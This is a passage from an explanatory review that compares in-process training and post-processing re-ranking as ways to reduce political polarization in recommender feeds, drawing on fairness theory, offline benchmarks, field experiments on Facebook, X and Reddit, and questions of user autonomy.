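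Re-ranking is limited too, because it can't show items outside the candidate set. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for building diversity into the model. In the Danish news data they used to test D-RDW, only 0.41% of articles mentioned both government and opposition parties, and the quotas required three such articles in a list of 20, so a random candidate set would need about 730 articles to contain three on average. However, changing only the ranking model in-process has the same limit, because the shortage arises during retrieval.

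### Finding the best list from limited data

Even if the joint method can produce every list, training still has to find the best one from a finite log. Operations researchers have studied a general version of this problem. Their two-step method first fits a model of the world to the data, then makes the best decision according to that model. Their integrated method fits the model based on how well its decisions would have turned out.

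*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by their regret, the extra cost of a decision over the best possible one. One of its examples is a seller who has to order stock before knowing the demand. For instance, if a missed sale costs a bakery nine times as much as an unsold loaf, the bakery should bake enough to meet demand on 90% of days. The two-step baker fits a bell curve to past demand and reads off the 90% point. The integrated baker picks whichever curve would have led to the lowest costs on past days, even if it fits the demand badly.

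If demand follows a bell curve, the two-step baker does better, because he estimates the average and spread using every day's demand in full, while the integrated choice depends mostly on days near the 90% point. With plenty of data, the integrated baker's average regret is about 60% higher.

But suppose customers want 10 loaves on 85% of days and 100 on market days. The 90% point of the fitted bell curve is then about 65 loaves, too many for ordinary days and too few for market days. If an unsold loaf costs 1, this baker loses about 94 a day, while one who bakes 100 loaves loses 76.5. More data won't help the two-step baker, because a bell curve is the wrong shape for this demand.

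*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) had proved a sharp version of this result. With enough data, the two-step method does better if the family of models includes the truth, and the integrated method does better if it doesn't. Elmachtoub and colleagues then showed that the size of the error also matters, which is important because no real model is exactly right. The two-step method can still be better at avoiding large regrets when the model is nearly right, but the integrated method does better once the model is wrong enough.

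A recommender's first step is predicting clicks, and its second is choosing a list. These theorems don't cover ranked lists, but they show that the second premise doesn't always hold. That premise compares the best possible results, but the joint optimum on a finite log may do worse with future users than a two-step solution.

Diversity also creates a difficulty for two-step methods. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of being interested in each of two posts. If the two interests are independent, the chance that at least one post appeals is 75%. If the user likes either both or neither, it is only 50%. A base recommender that predicts each post separately gives 50% for each post in both cases. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) connects the gap between the two approaches to such correlations, and constructs some problems where the two-step method is arbitrarily worse and others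 where it is optimal. The similarity term in MMR is in effect a guess at the missing correlation, so a re-ranker's performance depends on how good that guess is.

### Evidence from classification

Researchers have tested the two approaches most thoroughly on classifiers, which answer yes or no about one case at a time. A standard example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan and wants to make each type of error equally often in two groups. The bank must approve the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would not. Researchers call this condition equalized odds.

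*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where correcting a classifier after training fails badly. In one version, half of all applicants would repay. Group membership predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time, and payment history does so 90% of the time. A classifier trained only to minimize errors uses group membership alone. The correction step then has only the classifier's prediction and the applicant's group to work with, and these contain the same information. To satisfy equalized odds, its output can't depend on the group, so it is right only half the time at best. A classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds from the start would use payment history and be right 90% of the time.

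The failure depends on the first classifier outputting only yes or no. If it output the probability of repayment instead, applicants in the favoured group would score 99.4% with a good payment history and 68% with a bad one. In the other group, they would score 32% and 0.6%. A corrector could then separate good histories from bad by setting a different threshold for each group, approve everyone with a good history, and be right 90% of the time.

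An earlier theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro generalizes this: if the base scores are close to the best possible under squared error, correcting them afterwards is close to optimal. Woodworth and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can learn the best possible scores from finite data. They also show that correction can fail even under squared error if the model is too restricted, such as when it may use only one feature. Their own method trains a classifier on half of the data under an approximate version of the condition, then uses the other half to correct the remaining discrimination. They prove that this is close to the best possible use of the data, and that imposing the condition only during training is not.

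Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked at how often correction falls short in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six data sets, most of them from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income. For each main task, they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of methods, including pre-processing and in-process ones. They then took the most accurate model and chose a separate threshold for each racial group. At every level of inequality in error rates, the corrected model was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error.

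Cruz and Hardt also identified two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers had typically required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal while allowing other methods some slack, which made post-processing look less accurate. They had also compared methods built on different base models, so a method could win just because its base model made better predictions. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each fair model by resetting its thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness, which shows how good the underlying scores are.

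Training-time methods can still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that already included a fairness method, which was pre-processing on two tasks and in-process on the other. The best approach on those tasks was to correct that model's scores afterwards. Cruz and Hardt suggest that they didn't see Woodworth's failures because current methods already come close to the best possible scores on this kind of tabular data. They didn't test text or images.

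For some models, the choice makes no difference at all. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, prove this for a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The idea is visible in a model so simple that it predicts the same rating $c$ for everyone. If the real ratings are 1, 3 and 5, the squared error is

$$(1-c)^2 + (3-c)^2 + (5-c)^2 = 8 + 3(c-3)^2$$

The base model minimizes this error by choosing $c = 3$. Suppose the designer then adds a penalty for whatever they want to avoid. Because the 8 is constant, minimizing the error plus the penalty is the same as minimizing the distance from the base model's answer plus the penalty. Joint training and later correction therefore give the same $c$ for every weight on the penalty.

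The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but Ţifrea and colleagues found similar trade-offs for the two approaches in experiments on several standard data sets. This is compatible with Woodworth's result because Ţifrea's corrector is a small second model that uses all of the original inputs, while Woodworth's uses only the classifier's output and the group. Ţifrea and colleagues also found that correction could do much better than in-process training when few examples had group labels, because the part that keeps the corrected model close to the original doesn't require labels. This could help anyone who has political labels for only a small fraction of posts.

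### From classifiers to ranked lists

It is uncertain how much of this applies to recommenders. A bank can approve any number of applicants, but a feed has only one first place, so promoting one post demotes another. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) adapts equalized odds to ranked lists and has to correct for position bias, which a loan classifier doesn't need to do.

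The aims also differ. Equalized odds concerns error rates across many separate decisions, and setting a threshold for each group is enough to control those rates. Diversity is a property of the whole recommendation list, so no set of thresholds can guarantee it.

The theorem that favours correction also needs base scores close to the best possible. These are harder to get from a recommender's logs, which record reactions to only a tiny part of the catalogue, than from a census table of a million complete rows. The proof in FRAPPÉ doesn't cover matrix factorization in general, because matrix factorization learns the user and item vectors together. But if engineers hold the item vectors fixed, fitting each user becomes a linear regression, and joint training and correction are equivalent again.

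### Comparisons on news and films

Heitz and colleagues tested both kinds of method on the same news data. They used the Danish newspaper data, MIND (English-language articles and clicks from Microsoft's news service), and NeMig (a small German collection on migration). They compared the quota-based D-RDW with three neural networks and several re-rankers, including Steck's calibration method with the quotas as its target.

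The table shows the most accurate neural network on each data set. AUC is the accuracy measure from the earlier D-RDW test, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A party Gini of 0.25 means that the list meets the quotas exactly.

| Data | Network: AUC | Network: party Gini | Party Gini after calibration | D-RDW: AUC | D-RDW: party Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish newspaper | 0.564 | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.554 | 0.250 |
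| MIND | 0.626 | 0.896 | 0.250 | 0.511 | 0.250 |
| NeMig | 0.552 | 0.808 | 0.250 | 0.550 | 0.250 |

Both kinds of method meet the quotas on all three data sets. D-RDW is nearly as accurate as the best network on two of them, but hardly better than guessing on MIND. The gap on MIND reflects a weaker base model rather than the quotas, because the AUC is calculated from the random-walk scores before the quotas apply. Two other random-walk methods, which have no quotas, also did poorly on MIND, with AUCs of 0.512 and 0.532. Comparing methods that have different base models is the second mistake Cruz and Hardt describe.

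Heitz and colleagues take the AUC figures as evidence that re-rankers also keep lists relevant, but they didn't recalculate AUC after re-ranking. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much either kind of intervention reduces accuracy. A direct test would be to train one of the neural networks with a party-balance term in its loss, re-rank the recommendations of the same network trained without that term, and compare the accuracy of the two sets of recommendations at equal party balance.

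Zhang and colleagues did measure accuracy after each intervention, using MovieLens data. They compared MMR and a determinantal point process with their own in-process method, which uses bandits to adjust the numbers learned for each item. A version of their method that rewarded both accuracy and topic coverage reduced recall in the top ten by 5%, compared with 70% for MMR and 75% for the determinantal point process.

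The in-process method's large advantage in accuracy is hard to judge because the lists weren't equally diverse. The average distance between items rose by 12% with the bandits and by 84% with the determinantal process, but fell by 15% with MMR. MMR was probably badly set up, since it lost most of its accuracy and some of its diversity even though Zhang and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.9, close to the weight of 1 at which MMR changes nothing. In the small news-feed example earlier, MMR reduced total relevance by 8%, and in Steck's work on other MovieLens data, calibration reduced recall by about 5%.

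A control experiment raises doubts about the in-process method too. Using music purchase data, Zhang and colleagues set the bandits to optimize only the distance between items. Distance rose by 33%, and recall fell by just over 31%. When they instead changed the numbers representing the items at random, distance rose by 32% and recall fell by about as much as before. Almost all of the added variety on that measure therefore came from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction of the changes.

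### What past clicks can measure

Nearly all of these figures come from offline tests on old clicks, which give higher scores to lists that resemble what the old recommender showed. Suppose a reader would open any of ten posts about the congestion charge, six against it and four in favour, but the old recommender showed only the six against, so the log contains only those six clicks. A list of five posts against the charge would score five hits, while a list of three against and two in favour would score three. That is an apparent loss of 40%, even though the reader would have opened every post on either list.

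The news logs record readers' reactions to only a few of the articles a recommender can choose. In a typical session in the Danish test set, the reader was shown 11 articles and clicked one, while the recommenders chose 20 from a pool of more than 4,400. A random list of 20 would include any of those 11 articles only about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues give this mismatch as their reason for reporting accuracy only for the base models.

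This bias works against both in-process and post-processing methods. Because of it, engineers who tune the mitigation weight $\lambda$ on old clicks also tend to choose an intervention that changes little. They can partly compensate by giving more weight to clicks on rarely shown items, but that doesn't help with items nobody saw. The CIRS experiment avoided the problem by using nearly complete data from Kuaishou, but such data are rare.

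Live tests also avoid the errors of offline evaluation. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, review two decades of such tests in news recommendation. In one, on the Swiss site swissinfo.ch, offline evaluation had significantly underestimated how well a new method would do with real readers. In another, a Dutch financial newspaper spent ten days giving more weight to recent articles. The recommendations became more diverse and accuracy didn't change significantly, although a test with about 1,100 readers could easily miss a small loss.

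Holzleitner and colleagues ran a month-long test at the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. They let a personalized algorithm determine 20% of each article's ranking score, and both click rates and the variety of articles people read went up. But the control group saw a ranking with no personalization, which concentrated attention on the same popular stories. Adding variety to a feed that is already personalized may reduce accuracy more than this test suggests.

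Even in a live test, a change in clicks on recommendations may not reflect a change across the site. In a 2010 test at Google News, also in the review, a new method raised clicks on recommended articles by 30%, but the click rate for the whole site didn't rise, apparently because the recommendations drew clicks away from other parts of the page. Similarly, if a more diverse list loses some clicks, other parts of the page may gain them.

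### Accuracy after retraining

A single test also can't show what happens once a platform retrains its model on reactions to the corrected lists. Stoecker and colleagues report that in simulations over many rounds of retraining, some methods reduced bias at first but later stopped working. Yet they cite a survey of popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model.

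Of the 24 studies in their own review, all of which simulated retraining or tested on live users, 17 used in-process methods and only 3 used post-processing. This doesn't show that in-process methods work better, because 17 of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry, and such researchers are more likely to be able to retrain a real recommender. The search also covered bias in general, so few of the studies deal with political views.

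Few of these studies can show a trade-off between performance and fairness, because thirteen measured only performance, such as clicks, and four measured only fairness. The number that measured both is six in the paper's abstract but 29%, or seven of 24, in its text. The paper lists seven, but one isn't about recommenders, which may explain the difference. Of the six that are, four tested in-process methods, one changed the data before training, and one, on music, used post-processing.

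## Whether the interventions change what people see and think

Click logs can't show whether a more varied feed changed a reader's opinion of the other side, so researchers have to alter real people's feeds and survey them. They have done this in a few large experiments in the United States, mostly around presidential elections. Researchers easily changed what people saw, but the effects on what people thought were small or undetectable.

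### Moving hostile posts down and up

Piccardi and colleagues ran two ten-day experiments with their browser extension on X in the summer of 2024 and published the results in *Science* in 2025. In one, with 727 participants, the extension moved hostile political posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529, it inserted extra hostile posts from the participant's own political side. Each experiment had a control group whose posts stayed in X's order. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged so that the researchers could see what it normally contained.

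Politics and social issues made up 32% of the posts people saw in those three days. A third of these, or about one in ten of all posts, met the researchers' criteria for hostility. The first treatment then cut exposure to such posts by 91% compared with the control group, and the second raised it by 23%.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals only just exclude zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for its direction is stronger, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause.

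The extension also put short surveys in the feed. In these, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more of them reported similar increases. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

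All the participants were Democrats or Republicans who agreed to use X daily in a browser, and Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. People whose feeds contain almost no politics see few hostile posts to begin with, so they would presumably have changed less.

### Five re-rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested a wider range of corrections for longer. Their extension gave 9,386 people either the platforms' own ranking or one of five re-rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but the re-rankers started at different times, and some did not start on Facebook until late October. By the final survey in January, participants had used altered feeds for roughly three to four months.

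The main outcome was an index of affective polarization, which combined thermometer ratings of both parties with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each. Stray and colleagues report that the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD) across all five re-rankers. The SD is based on how much people in the control group differ from one another. On the thermometer alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40.

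An asterisk in the table marks a result that would come up less than 5% of the time if the re-ranker had no effect. The last three columns give changes in minutes per day on desktop computers.

| Re-ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
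| Political posts that appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Posts that contradict stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five re-rankers seem to have reduced polarization, but only two of the reductions are statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show that any re-ranker worked better than another. The estimated effect of moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down was nearly three times that of moving constructive posts up alone. That fits with what Piccardi and colleagues found, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

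There are several reasons to treat the overall result with caution. The 1.5-degree change is not quite significant at the 5% level when tested on its own. Most of the other outcomes did not change significantly, including support for political violence, empathy with the other party and well-being, although trust in people generally rose by 1.7 points out of 100. About 17,000 people installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the final survey, but treated participants were no more likely to drop out than the control group. Among people who had not used X just before the experiment, the estimated reduction was about half as large and not significant. Re-ranking may work mainly on X, or this group may have been too small to detect an effect.

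Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-degree effect similar to Piccardi's 2.1, but Piccardi's figure is for warmth towards the other party alone. Theirs is for the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, which also narrows when people cool towards their own side. Their participants seem to have warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by about the same amount, though neither change was significant by itself. If the two changes were equal, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 degrees, a third of Piccardi's figure.

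The re-rankers also slightly worsened users' experience of social media. The survey asked users whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been badly affected by something, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that contradict stereotypes.

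Of the two explanations Stray and colleagues offer, the one that fits the results better is that news can be depressing and contradiction unpleasant. The other is that these two re-rankers brought in posts from accounts people did not follow, but the re-ranker that chose posts with appeal to both parties did so too, and it hardly changed the score. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds that it never really tested the re-rankers on users beforehand, so some of the harm may be avoidable. Added news reduced polarization most and had the worst effect on experience. It also failed to make people better informed about current events, which was its designers' main aim.

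Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (where average use was about 5.5 minutes), 0.20 fewer on Reddit (about 2) and 0.32 more on X (about 3). The paper presents these as results for all five re-rankers, but they match its separate results for the first two in the table almost exactly. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and only +0.13 for X, where one re-ranker reduced use by half a minute. The reported increase on X therefore probably describes two re-rankers rather than five.

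### What Meta's experiments found

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The lead academics controlled the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence.

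In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how one-sided people's feeds were. The median American user got 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 15% from the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from their own side. By this measure, one-sided feeds are common, but most people still see some content from the other side. Explicitly political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

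The researchers then ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 users, in which Facebook demoted all content from like-minded sources, political or not, in the treatment group's feeds. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of the content this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, which supplied 36% instead of 26%, while sources from the other side supplied 28% instead of 21%. Users in the treatment group also reacted more readily to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less readily to posts from the other side.

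None of this had a detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues also ran 272 tests on subgroups, including people whose feeds had been especially one-sided before the experiment, and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests.

In another experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with one that showed the newest posts first. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer reports that on Facebook the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but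 the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Content from the user's own side fell from 54% to 48%, and content from the other side from 21% to 19%. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement on issues or political knowledge.

The ordinary feed also changed during this experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Facebook data set, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy news's share of all news views fell by about 24% from election day to early March,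 so the emergency changes may account for a good part of that difference. Their period and their definition of "untrustworthy" don't exactly match the experiment's.

This criticism is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to read the result on attitudes. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually careful version of Facebook's algorithm. The ordinary version might have done worse against the chronological feed.

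### Why the results differ

The results most likely differ because the experiments removed different things. Like-minded posts are not necessarily hostile, and when Facebook demoted like-minded sources, the uncivil share of people's feeds fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts, which had made up a tenth of the feed. Measured as a share of the feed, that change was more than 25 times as large, though the definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement also attributes the contrast with Meta's results mostly to the algorithms tested.

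This explanation fits the chronological feed less well, because that feed nearly halved uncivil content and still had no effect. But if uncivil content again made up about 3% of the feed at the start, halving it would remove only about 1.5% of the feed. The chronological feed also showed people more political and more untrustworthy content, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

Political posts also made up a larger share of participants' feeds on X (32%) than on Facebook (7%), so a re-ranker that acts only on political posts can change more of the feed on X.

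Adding hostile content may also have a larger effect than removing it. In Piccardi's experiments, inserting an average of 11 hostile posts a day changed feelings about as much as demoting 85. The confidence intervals are too wide for a precise comparison, and people might not have scrolled far enough to see many of the demoted posts even in their original positions. Nyhan and colleagues raise the same possibility about like-minded content. For ethical reasons they only reduced it, so their result doesn't show that increasing it would be harmless.

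In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, suggest that the changes may not have lasted long enough to have an effect, and note that people have other sources of information. Duration can't fully explain the results, since Meta's experiments ran for three months and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after one week. The intensity of an election can't fully explain them either, because Piccardi and Stray also ran their experiments during one.

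The timing of the survey could matter more. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked people how they felt about both political sides after each post they read. People felt warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other after posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm than after posts from a chronological feed. These reactions may not last. Piccardi's estimate was higher when measured in the feed (3.2 degrees) than on the day after the experiment (2.1), though the difference is well within the margin of error.

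Stray and colleagues found an effect and Nyhan and colleagues did not, but their results are closer than that suggests. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which is over four times the change Stray and colleagues found. However, they also calculate that their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, so an effect the size of Stray's would probably have shown up. On the present evidence, reducing hostility helps a little, and reducing agreement helps less or not at all.

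### Whether the effects last

Neither browser-extension experiment measured what happens when people go back to an ordinary feed. Piccardi's last survey came a day after the treatment ended, and Stray's came while the treatment in that study was still running.

Stray and colleagues argue that lasting effects matter less for a re-ranker, which a platform can leave on indefinitely, than for a one-off remedy such as a conversation with someone from the other party. A review they cite found that attempts to reduce polarization, most of them one-off, shift the thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average, but it raised doubts about how long the effects last. The announcement of Stray's project calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". Results so far show little sign of compounding, since several months of Stray's re-rankers produced no larger change than one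 week of Piccardi's.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found one way a feed can keep affecting people after they stop using it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Some were already using their assigned feed and others had to switch, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

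Turning on the algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative. Of those who switched to it from the chronological feed, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Their policy priorities and views on the war in Ukraine also moved to the right. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. A lack of data can't explain the difference, because three times as many participants had started with the algorithmic feed. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

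Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. Of the people who turned the algorithm on, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. In a chronological feed, those who had used the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not, so switching it off would not have returned them to their old feed.

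The same mechanism could explain why chronological feeds did not change participants' attitudes in the Meta experiment. Participants had probably found some of their pages and groups through Facebook's algorithm, and they kept those pages and groups when the ranking changed.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. They were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off, but these users may also have wanted control more, which nobody measured. The data on followed accounts come from fewer than half of the participants. The shift to the right was mostly among Republicans and independents, and it reflects what X promoted in 2023.

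Removing an intervention may not restore users' old feeds, because they keep any accounts they followed while it was active. This could also help designers, because if a re-ranker leads people to follow thoughtful accounts from the other side, some of the benefit might last after it is removed.

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated how people's opinions and the accounts they follow change together. Each of 500 simulated users has an opinion between −1 and 1 and follows about 15 others. At each step, users move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. For example, someone at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.5 and 0.9 ignores the second and, if the strength of influence is 0.5, moves halfway towards the first, to 0.35. Users sometimes unfollow an account they disagree with and follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

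In Zhao and colleagues' model, when the recommender picked posts close to each user's opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. Polarization came later than when the recommender suggested users with shared contacts, but eventually became more intense. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a platform should first change which content it recommends and later address the links between users. Once users follow only people they agree with, varied recommendations have little effect because users ignore posts too far from their own view.

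Corrections to the links can also fall short over time. Akpinar and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a network that suggests new contacts to its users. Common fairness corrections equalize how often groups appear in the suggestions or how much they benefit from them. In the simulation, these corrections looked fair in aggregate but did not stop bias from growing in the long run. The study concerned advantages between groups, not political opinions, but it illustrates the risk of judging a correction by a single round of recommendations.

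### When opposing views harden opinions

The best-known evidence that showing people opposing views can backfire comes from Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*. They paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. After a month, Republicans' policy views had become substantially more conservative. Democrats' views had become slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

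Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that raised exposure to the other party's content have found both increases and decreases in polarization. Yet people often cite it as a general fact about social media that exposure to opposing views worsens polarization. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, write this about Twitter.

Most of the later tests described here found no backfire. In a 2021 study by the economist Ro'ee Levy, people subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the other side. Stray and colleagues report that this reduced polarization by about one degree on the thermometer. In the Nyhan experiment, the share of content from the other side rose by a third, and people's opinions became neither more extreme nor more moderate.

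Stray's re-ranker for posts that contradict stereotypes came closest to deliberately confronting people with surprising political content. It didn't increase polarization. However, compared with the control group, people who used it thought the other party was slightly more supportive of political violence, the opposite of what its designers wanted. That difference is not significant at the 5% level and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test this re-ranker again before using it widely.

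The studies may disagree partly because the opposing views came from different sources. Bail's participants heard from politicians and commentators, whose job often includes attacking the other party. Levy's heard from news outlets, and Nyhan's from friends, pages and groups they had chosen themselves. The studies also differ in what they measured. Bail and colleagues asked about policy, while Levy's one-degree change is in feelings about the parties, and someone can become firmer in their opinions while disliking their opponents less. Nyhan and colleagues measured both and found no change in either.

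In C. Thi Nguyen's account, opposing views should backfire mainly among people who have learned to distrust outsiders. None of these experiments singled out such people. Nyhan and colleagues analyzed users with very one-sided feeds separately, but a one-sided feed is weak evidence of distrust. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if a small group was harmed. Designers have some reason to believe that showing most people more opposing views is safe, but little evidence about members of an echo chamber in the strict sense.

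### Why the two kinds have hardly been compared on people

Both browser-extension experiments tested post-processing, the only one of the two kinds of intervention that outsiders can test. Even with the company's help, the Meta researchers demoted certain sources or replaced the ranking with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's whole algorithm with no algorithm. None of these studies trained a recommender with a mitigation term in its loss and then surveyed its users.

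A reader sees only the finished list, so an in-process and a post-processing method that produce the same posts in the same order will have the same immediate effect on that reader. Piccardi and colleagues' findings on hostile posts should therefore apply equally to a model trained to give such posts low scores.

In-process and post-processing interventions can affect people differently if they produce different lists. For example, an in-process change to retrieval can bring in posts that a re-ranker never receives. Their effects can also diverge over time, as each intervention changes the clicks and follows that later recommendations depend on. A one-week experiment would miss most of that divergence, and no one has run a long experiment that compares the two.

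Such a comparison would need a very large sample. Suppose the two kinds differed in their effect on polarization by 0.015 SD, about half of the whole effect that Stray and colleagues found. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level from final surveys alone, researchers would need

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.015^2} \approx 70{,}000$$

people in each group. An earlier survey of the same people would help, because the researchers could subtract out most of the differences that existed from the start. If the two surveys had a correlation of 0.8, about 25,000 people per group would be enough. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment to get 9,386 participants for all six of their groups.

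A platform could easily reach those numbers and include phones, which the extensions did not cover. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts a re-ranker for everyone, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues similarly note that the Meta experiments could not capture how an algorithm changes what people choose to post. Either an in-process method or a re-ranker could produce these effects, since they depend on how many people have the new ranking, but nobody has measured them for either method.

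## User autonomy

A complaint that a feed violates users' autonomy may mean any of four things. Users may not know that someone has altered the feed. They may know but have no way to refuse the changes. They may be able to refuse the changes but not adjust them. Or the feed may have manipulated them, which here means shaping what they want by bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons.

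A platform can address one of these complaints without addressing the others. A notice that the feed now includes opposing views informs users but doesn't let them opt out. A chronological feed lets them opt out of the ranking but not adjust it. Topic settings let them adjust what they see, but someone who has spent years in a feed designed to hold their attention may choose more of what they came to like through that feed.

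### The separate-layer argument

Post-processing arguably respects user autonomy better than in-process methods do, because a re-ranker is a separate layer on top of a recommender that works without it. The platform can disclose this layer, let users turn it off, or let them replace it with another. In-process training spreads the correction through the model's learned parameters, leaving no separate component to identify or turn off.

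A platform can disclose a re-ranker, but it can also run one without telling users. Most participants in the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect. That majority includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice, so the share who noticed no effect may have been lower among people with altered feeds. But everyone in the experiment had agreed to install software that might change their feed, so ordinary users would have less reason to be suspicious.

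Post-processing makes it easy to tell users how the mitigation changed their recommendations. The software has both the original list and the corrected one, so a label could show that a post moved from second to thirtieth. A platform that trained its model with a joint loss would need a second model, trained without the mitigation term, to provide the same information.

The usefulness of an off switch also depends on its design. *Ineffective by design* (Matteo Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch case about the option to turn off personalized ranking on Facebook and Instagram. Both platforms returned to the personalized feed whenever a user started a new session or moved between sections of the app. Users who chose the non-personalized feed also lost some of the usual functions. An Amsterdam court found in October 2025 that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed users'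 autonomy. Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026.

The same case undermines the contrast with in-process methods. Users were switching off the whole personalized ranking, including everything the model had learned. A platform can also let users switch off a model trained to reduce polarization, by keeping a version trained without that goal. Running two models takes more resources than skipping a re-ranking step, but the switch would look the same to users.

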